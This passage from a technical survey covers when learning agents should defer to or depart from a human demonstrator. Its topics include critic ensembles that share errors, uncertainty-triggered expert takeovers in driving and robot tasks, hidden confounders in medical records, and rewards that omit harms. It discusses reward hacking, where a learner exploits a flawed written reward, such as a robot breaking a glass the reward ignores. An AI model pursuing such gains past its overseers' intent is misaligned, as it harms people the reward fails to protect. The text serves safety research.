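| Pessimistic agent | The agent follows its worst-case plan, and defers if that is worth zero | Probably no first-time events, and the mentor's performance in the limit | The true environment is on the list |
| Golden Handcuffs | A mentor acts if the expected value is too low | No simple event before a mentor causes it, with a rate for performance | The true environment is on the list |
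| Pessimistic imitator | The demonstrator may act wherever models disagree | Unlikely events stay unlikely, with a limit on queries | The true demonstrator is on the list |
| Asking in unfamiliar states | The mentor acts | A shrinking average loss compared with the mentor | A known policy class and a reliable measure of distance |

The world-model μ_E shows why an ensemble can miss a danger. Suppose a robot arm has never left its cage, and five critics all score a reach outside it at 0.9. Their disagreement is zero, so the lower bound is also 0.9. The pessimistic agent gives the same reach a worst-case value of zero, because its list of world-models includes one in which leaving the cage is ruinous. Nothing in training on experience from inside the cage would lead a critic to represent such a world. A designer could add one by hand for each danger they think of, but the theorem is appealing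 because it also covers dangers nobody thought of.

A large neural network might instead learn to approximate the ideal agent's predictions. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) examines which of the guarantees would still hold. A predictor can match the ideal one perfectly on everything that happened in training and still differ from it by any amount on actions that nobody took. In the example, it could omit μ_E entirely without worsening its training score.

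Even where training does provide evidence, a small average error can hide a large one in a rare environment. In the worst case, the prediction error in one environment grows in proportion to

κ · η / w

where η is the predictor's average excess error in training, w is the environment's prior weight, and κ measures how much more often the new policy visits some situation than the training policy did. With η = 0.001, w = 0.01 and κ = 10, this is 1, a thousand times the average error. Suwandi proves that errors of this order can really occur.

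An approximate agent can make sure it defers whenever the ideal agent would by leaving a margin for error. If its value estimates could be wrong by 0.2 and the ideal agent defers when the value falls to −1, the approximate agent can defer at −0.8. But Suwandi also gives a counterexample in which matching every decision to defer is not enough to avoid the harmful event. When neither agent defers, the approximate agent chooses an action using its own predictions, and it may choose one that the ideal agent would have rejected.

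## When is the learner's confidence itself mistaken?

A learner can pass a strict test for departing from demonstrated actions and still do worse than the demonstrator, because the test accounts only for errors that its measure of uncertainty detects. It may miss errors that arise when critics share a mistake, when the records lack something the demonstrator saw, or when the reward omits something the demonstrator took into account.

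### Critics that agree and are wrong

An early experiment gave reason to doubt ensembles. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, trained four or ten critics on a million recorded steps of an expert controlling a simulated hopping robot. They then trained a policy to pick the actions on which the critics disagreed least. With a perfect measure of uncertainty, this policy would have imitated the expert, because the data contained only the expert's actions. Neither ensemble kept the policy to those actions, and the policy performed worse than a method that directly restricts the learner to actions like the recorded ones. However, the ensembles kept the value estimates stable, and the larger one measured uncertainty more accurately.

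Disagreement can miss errors because each critic's estimate of the gain from departing has three parts:

estimated gain = true gain + error shared by all critics + the critic's own error

Only the last part, each critic's own error, differs between critics. Suppose departing really loses 0.10, the shared error is +0.15, and the critics' own errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The mean estimate is 0.05, and with k = 1.64 the lower bound is 0.017, so the learner departs. Raising k to 3 would prevent this mistake, but might not do so later in training. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) reports that disagreement generally falls during training as the critics become more aligned. If the standard deviation falls to 0.01 and the shared error remains, the lower bound with k = 3 is 0.02 and the learner departs.

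*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) derives a similar result for ensembles of judges that score a model's answers. The judges' scores and disagreement cannot reveal an error they share unless the designer adds an outside reference or further assumptions.

Training all critics towards the same targets, as SPReD and many other methods do, can add to the problem. *Why So Pessimistic?* shows that if those targets include a penalty for disagreement, the penalty can turn into a bonus, because a network's scores for different actions are linked and lowering one can raise another. Suppose action A has a penalty of 0.1, a later action B has a penalty of 0.5, and each unit taken off B's score adds 0.4 to A's. A's total penalty is then 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.1, a bonus. At least one action received such a bonus in 221 of 1,000 simulated runs with simple linear critics.

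The remedy is to train each critic towards its own estimates and apply the penalty only afterwards. The penalty is then a standard deviation, which cannot be negative. When a simulated four-legged robot had to cross two large mazes, an ensemble of 64 critics trained this way scored about 72, while CQL scored about 15. Ensembles with shared pessimistic targets failed completely, although the programs differed by only two lines of code.

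Shared targets probably don't explain the 2019 failure, because Fujimoto and colleagues used separate batches for each critic and, it seems, separate targets. A likelier cause is that the data came only from an expert. *Why So Pessimistic?* found that even independent critics can need an extra CQL-style penalty on such data, since it contains no examples of worse actions. A learner with a good demonstrator is likely to have this kind of data, so it may need the penalty too.

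Some papers still defend ensembles. *UNIQ* (2026) argues that ensemble disagreement is low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, as an offline learner needs, but that its scale varies across tasks. *UNIQ* therefore uses conformal calibration, which sets the width of an interval from errors on held-out data. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds uncertainty sets jointly from the critics' scores for all actions in a state, which can preserve the correlations between scores needed to test the difference between them.

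Both are improvements, but neither removes an error that the critics share. Calibration on the demonstrator's records measures errors only on actions the demonstrator took, and a departure may be an action that isn't in those records. Critics with different architectures would share fewer mistakes, and a penalty on rare actions applies even when the critics agree. The surest check is to try the action somewhere safe. Offline methods can't do this, so the objection is much stronger against them.

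### Uncertainty in the wrong places

A learner's uncertainty can also be a poor guide to when it needs help. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from simulated driving, in which the learner requests an expert takeover when its ensemble of policies disagrees about the next action by more than a set threshold. When the car in front suddenly turned right, disagreement stayed below the threshold and the learner didn't request help, although the expert judged that it needed it. Later the learner requested help on a curve that the expert thought the learner could handle alone.

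Lowering the threshold can't fix this. A threshold low enough to catch the turning car would make the learner ask for help on even more harmless curves. Rescaling the uncertainty doesn't help either, because the learner would still be more uncertain about the harmless curve than about the turning car.

The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM) instead learns to predict when the expert would intervene. It trains a score towards −1 for the expert's actions and towards +1 for the learner's actions that differ substantially from them. It also passes scores back from later states to earlier ones, so the learner can ask for help before it gets into trouble. The learner requests help when the score is in the top 5% of scores on its own recent experience.

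Each method in the next table was limited to 2,000 steps of the expert's attention. The figures are success rates when the learner later acted alone. In Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger, uncertainty determines when the learner gets help.

| Method | Driving | Grid navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble-DAgger | 60% | 38% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 58% | 42% |
| AIM | 82% | 63% |

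Without the step that passes scores backwards, AIM's driving success rate fell to 57%, no better than the uncertainty methods. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from predicting trouble.

A person watching the road would have noticed the turning car, but constant attention is demanding. Two methods in which the expert watched continuously and decided when to intervene reached only 61% and 62% in driving with the same budget.

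AIM has a more basic limit when the learner is meant to improve on its demonstrator, because it treats any large difference from the expert as a mistake. If the learner found a better route than the expert's, AIM would tend to hand control to the expert. Cai and colleagues assume that the expert acts correctly, and they used trained networks as experts instead of people.

The best defense of using uncertainty is that it should accompany an estimate of danger rather than replace it. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) applies this principle to a robot controller. The controller's safety critic predicts both the risk of a future violation, such as pressing too hard, and how uncertain that prediction is. If either number is too high, a recovery policy trained on human demonstrations takes over. The critic is a single network that outputs a distribution, so it can estimate uncertainty without an ensemble.

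One study compared a method's uncertainty estimates with those of dropout and an ensemble while a real robot inserted a USB plug. AUROC measures how well the estimates rank cases, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Measure | Dropout | Ensemble | SEVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, familiar conditions | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
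| AUROC, changed conditions | 0.62 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Calibration error, familiar conditions | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Calibration error, changed conditions | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The ensemble ranked cases almost as well as SEVI, but its confidence was badly calibrated. Because the ranking was already good, calibration could fix much of this error, unlike the failure in the driving example.

SEVI had 15 unsafe events during USB training when it used both risk and uncertainty to decide when to intervene, compared with 32 when it used risk alone. The final success rate was also higher, at 83% compared with 66%. Across this task and two simulated ones, the combined rule led to 479 unsafe events and risk alone led to 626. Shithil and Liu report that the combined rule led to 31.1% fewer unsafe events than uncertainty alone, which implies that uncertainty alone led to about 695, the most of the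 three.

The comparison may somewhat overstate the combined rule's advantage. With the same thresholds, the combined rule intervenes wherever either single rule would, so part of the gain could come from intervening more often. A risk-only rule with a lower threshold would have been a fairer comparison. The critic is also unreliable under changed conditions, detecting only 57% of unsafe attempts at the USB task. Shithil and Liu state that SEVI gives no formal guarantee. SEVI also never tests whether the recovery policy's action is better than the one it replaces.

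### What the demonstrator saw

More data reduces sampling error, but it can make a learner more confident in a wrong answer if the demonstrator acted on information that the records lack. Suppose doctors choose between drugs A and B. Half of the patients are severely ill, which the doctors can see but the records don't show. Doctors give A to 90% of severe patients and 10% of mild ones. In 2,000 cases, this would happen:

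| Patients | Given A | Survived | Given B | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 540 (60%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 85 (85%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| All, as recorded | 1,000 | 625 (62.5%) | 1,000 | 850 (85%) |

B appears 22.5 percentage points better because most patients who received it were mildly ill. If everyone received B, 65% would survive, compared with 72.5% if everyone received A and 73.75% under the doctors' own choices.

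Suppose a learner switches to B if the one-sided 95% lower bound on B's advantage is above zero. If the estimates match the percentages in the table, 30 records give a lower bound of about −3 points, and the learner keeps the doctors' choices. With 200 records the bound is about +13 points, and with 20,000 it is +22, so the additional data lead the learner to switch to B by mistake. No ordinary confidence level would prevent the switch with 20,000 records, because B's apparent lead is about 37 standard errors.

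*Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) describes a similar case, in which an observational study linked hormone replacement therapy to 40–50% fewer cases of coronary heart disease. In a parallel randomised trial, researchers had to stop the treatment early because heart disease had increased among the women who received it. One explanation is that women who chose the therapy also tended to exercise and eat well, which the observational study had not fully recorded.

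The hidden factor that affects both the choice and the outcome is called a confounder. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) notes that when there is one, the true effect of an action generally can't be determined from the records without further assumptions or information. In the drug example, the totals would be the same if all patients were equally ill and B really did save 85% of them, so no test on the records can distinguish that case from the confounded one.

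In *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023), Pace, Yèche and colleagues call the uncertainty caused by hidden confounding "delphic". They train several models that include a hidden variable and fit the records, then measure how much the models' estimates of an action's value differ. In a simulation of sepsis treatment that hid whether the patient had diabetes, more data reduced epistemic uncertainty but not delphic uncertainty.

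Their method subtracts a penalty for delphic uncertainty from CQL's training target. They tested it on intensive-care records by deliberately hiding variables from the learners, and used those variables again when estimating each policy's value. Higher scores are better:

| Hidden variables | Imitation | CQL | CQL with delphic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Age | 64.7 | 64.4 | 66.5 |
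| All 14 | 59.6 | 59.3 | 62.2 |

CQL's advantage over imitation disappeared once an important variable was missing. This is expected, because CQL penalises rare actions and a confounded action can be common. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that conservative methods cannot make up for data that don't identify an effect, and that several estimators may agree because they share an assumption. The delphic penalty helped, but it depends on which hidden-variable models the designer trains. Those models may not include the true one, just as the pessimistic agents' lists of hypotheses may not.

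A designer can also assume a limit on how much the hidden factor changes the odds of treatment, as Jin and colleagues did in the job-training study. Kallus and Zhou call this limit Γ and choose the policy with the best worst-case improvement over a baseline. Suppose the baseline in the drug example gives A to everyone. With Γ = 1.5, B's lowest possible survival rate is 79% and A's highest is 71%, so the method still switches to B. With Γ = 2, B's lowest is 74% and A's highest is 77%, so it keeps A. The records can't determine Γ, but a designer can estimate it roughly by checking how much the odds would change if each recorded variable were left out. In tests on the hormone trial's data with an artificial benefit added to treatment, the method avoided harm and found some improvements, but it was too cautious when the treatment helped almost everyone.

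As with ordinary pessimism, the learner also has to consider the worst case for its improvement over the demonstrator. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calculate a lower bound on each action's value by assuming the worst possible outcome whenever the demonstrator chose something else. On twelve Atari games with parts of the screen hidden from the learner, their method consistently outperformed standard deep Q-learning. In the drug example, however, the lower bounds are 0.5 × 85% = 42.5% for B and 0.5 × 62.5% = 31.25% for A. A learner that picks the action with the higher bound gives everyone B and does worse than the doctors.

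A human check can help more here than better statistics, because people may still have the missing information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) proposes a test for whether they do. The test pairs patients whose records are nearly identical, swaps the experts' predictions within randomly chosen pairs, and checks whether this makes the predictions less accurate. If it usually does, the experts probably know something that isn't in the records. The test found such knowledge in emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit patients with gastrointestinal bleeding, even though a standard risk score was arguably more accurate than the doctors. A learner that outperforms its demonstrator on average may therefore still discard useful information. The test works best for predictions, because treatment decisions also change the outcome.

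Even a perfect randomised trial doesn't settle whether to replace the demonstrator. In the drug example, a trial that didn't record severity would correctly show that A is better on average, yet giving everyone A saves slightly fewer patients than the doctors do. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* (Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud, 2026) addresses this problem by using the human's intended choice as an input. A trial that also recorded each doctor's intention would show that A works better for patients whose doctors would choose A, and B works better for the rest, so the best rule would be to follow the doctors.

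The human's intended choice is informative even when it is wrong, and in some cases the best rule is to do the opposite. But people have little reason to think carefully about a choice that an algorithm will override. Laurendeau and colleagues therefore let the human decide until switching to the algorithm becomes better, at a point that can differ between patients. If the necessary data are available, the best such rule is at least as good as either the human or the algorithm alone. This seems to me the strongest reply to the objection about hidden information, because it keeps the demonstrator's knowledge and still allows departures. It requires data that link what the human would have chosen to what happened under other choices, which ordinary trials don't record.

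### What the reward leaves out

Suppose a robot's demonstrator always carries blocks around a glass of water, but the reward counts only the blocks in place. A straight path through the glass is faster, and the critics correctly estimate its gain in reward at 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The departure passes the test on the difference for any k below 20, and more data would make the result clearer. If breaking the glass does 0.50 of harm that the reward omits, departing causes a net loss of 0.30.

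The estimate is accurate, so a stricter threshold or better calibration would not help, and a different critic would learn the same value. The same problem could affect hospital policies trained on an organ-failure score. Zhao's example is a reward for short hospital stays, which can encourage doctors to discharge patients too early.

A defender can fairly reply that no test of value was ever meant to check the reward, and that the fault lies with whoever wrote it. The demonstrator's behaviour may also limit the damage. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) considers a written reward that correlates with the true one while the demonstrator, or another reference policy, is acting. It proves that a learner can still improve the true reward if it stays close enough to the states and actions that the reference policy visits. In simplified form, an improvement is certain if

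G > √((1 − r²) · D)

G is the gain in the written reward, measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, and r is the correlation between the two rewards. D is the chi-squared distance from CQL's objective, except that it compares how often the policies visit each state-action pair. With r = 0.9 and G = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.44 when D is 1, so the true reward must rise. When D is 2, the right-hand side is 0.62, and the true reward may fall.

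In experiments on several tasks where the written reward was easy to exploit, limiting this distance led to higher true rewards than limiting how much the learner's choices differed within each state. However, the guarantee depends on r, and calculating r requires the true reward, which nobody has written down. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), still assumes that the correlation holds under the reference policy. A designer could estimate r by asking people to rate a sample of the demonstrator's steps, but the ratings would give little information about breaking a glass if the demonstrator never broke one.

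A person who reviews the proposed path before the robot takes it would probably notice the glass. Such review works if departures are few and their consequences are visible, which is another reason to prefer rules under which the learner rarely departs. Zhao cautions that reviewers can become too trusting or tire of frequent alerts, so a study of such a system should record when reviewers override it. For harms that designers already know about, Zhao recommends strict rules instead of large negative rewards, because a learner may accept a negative reward to get a larger gain elsewhere.
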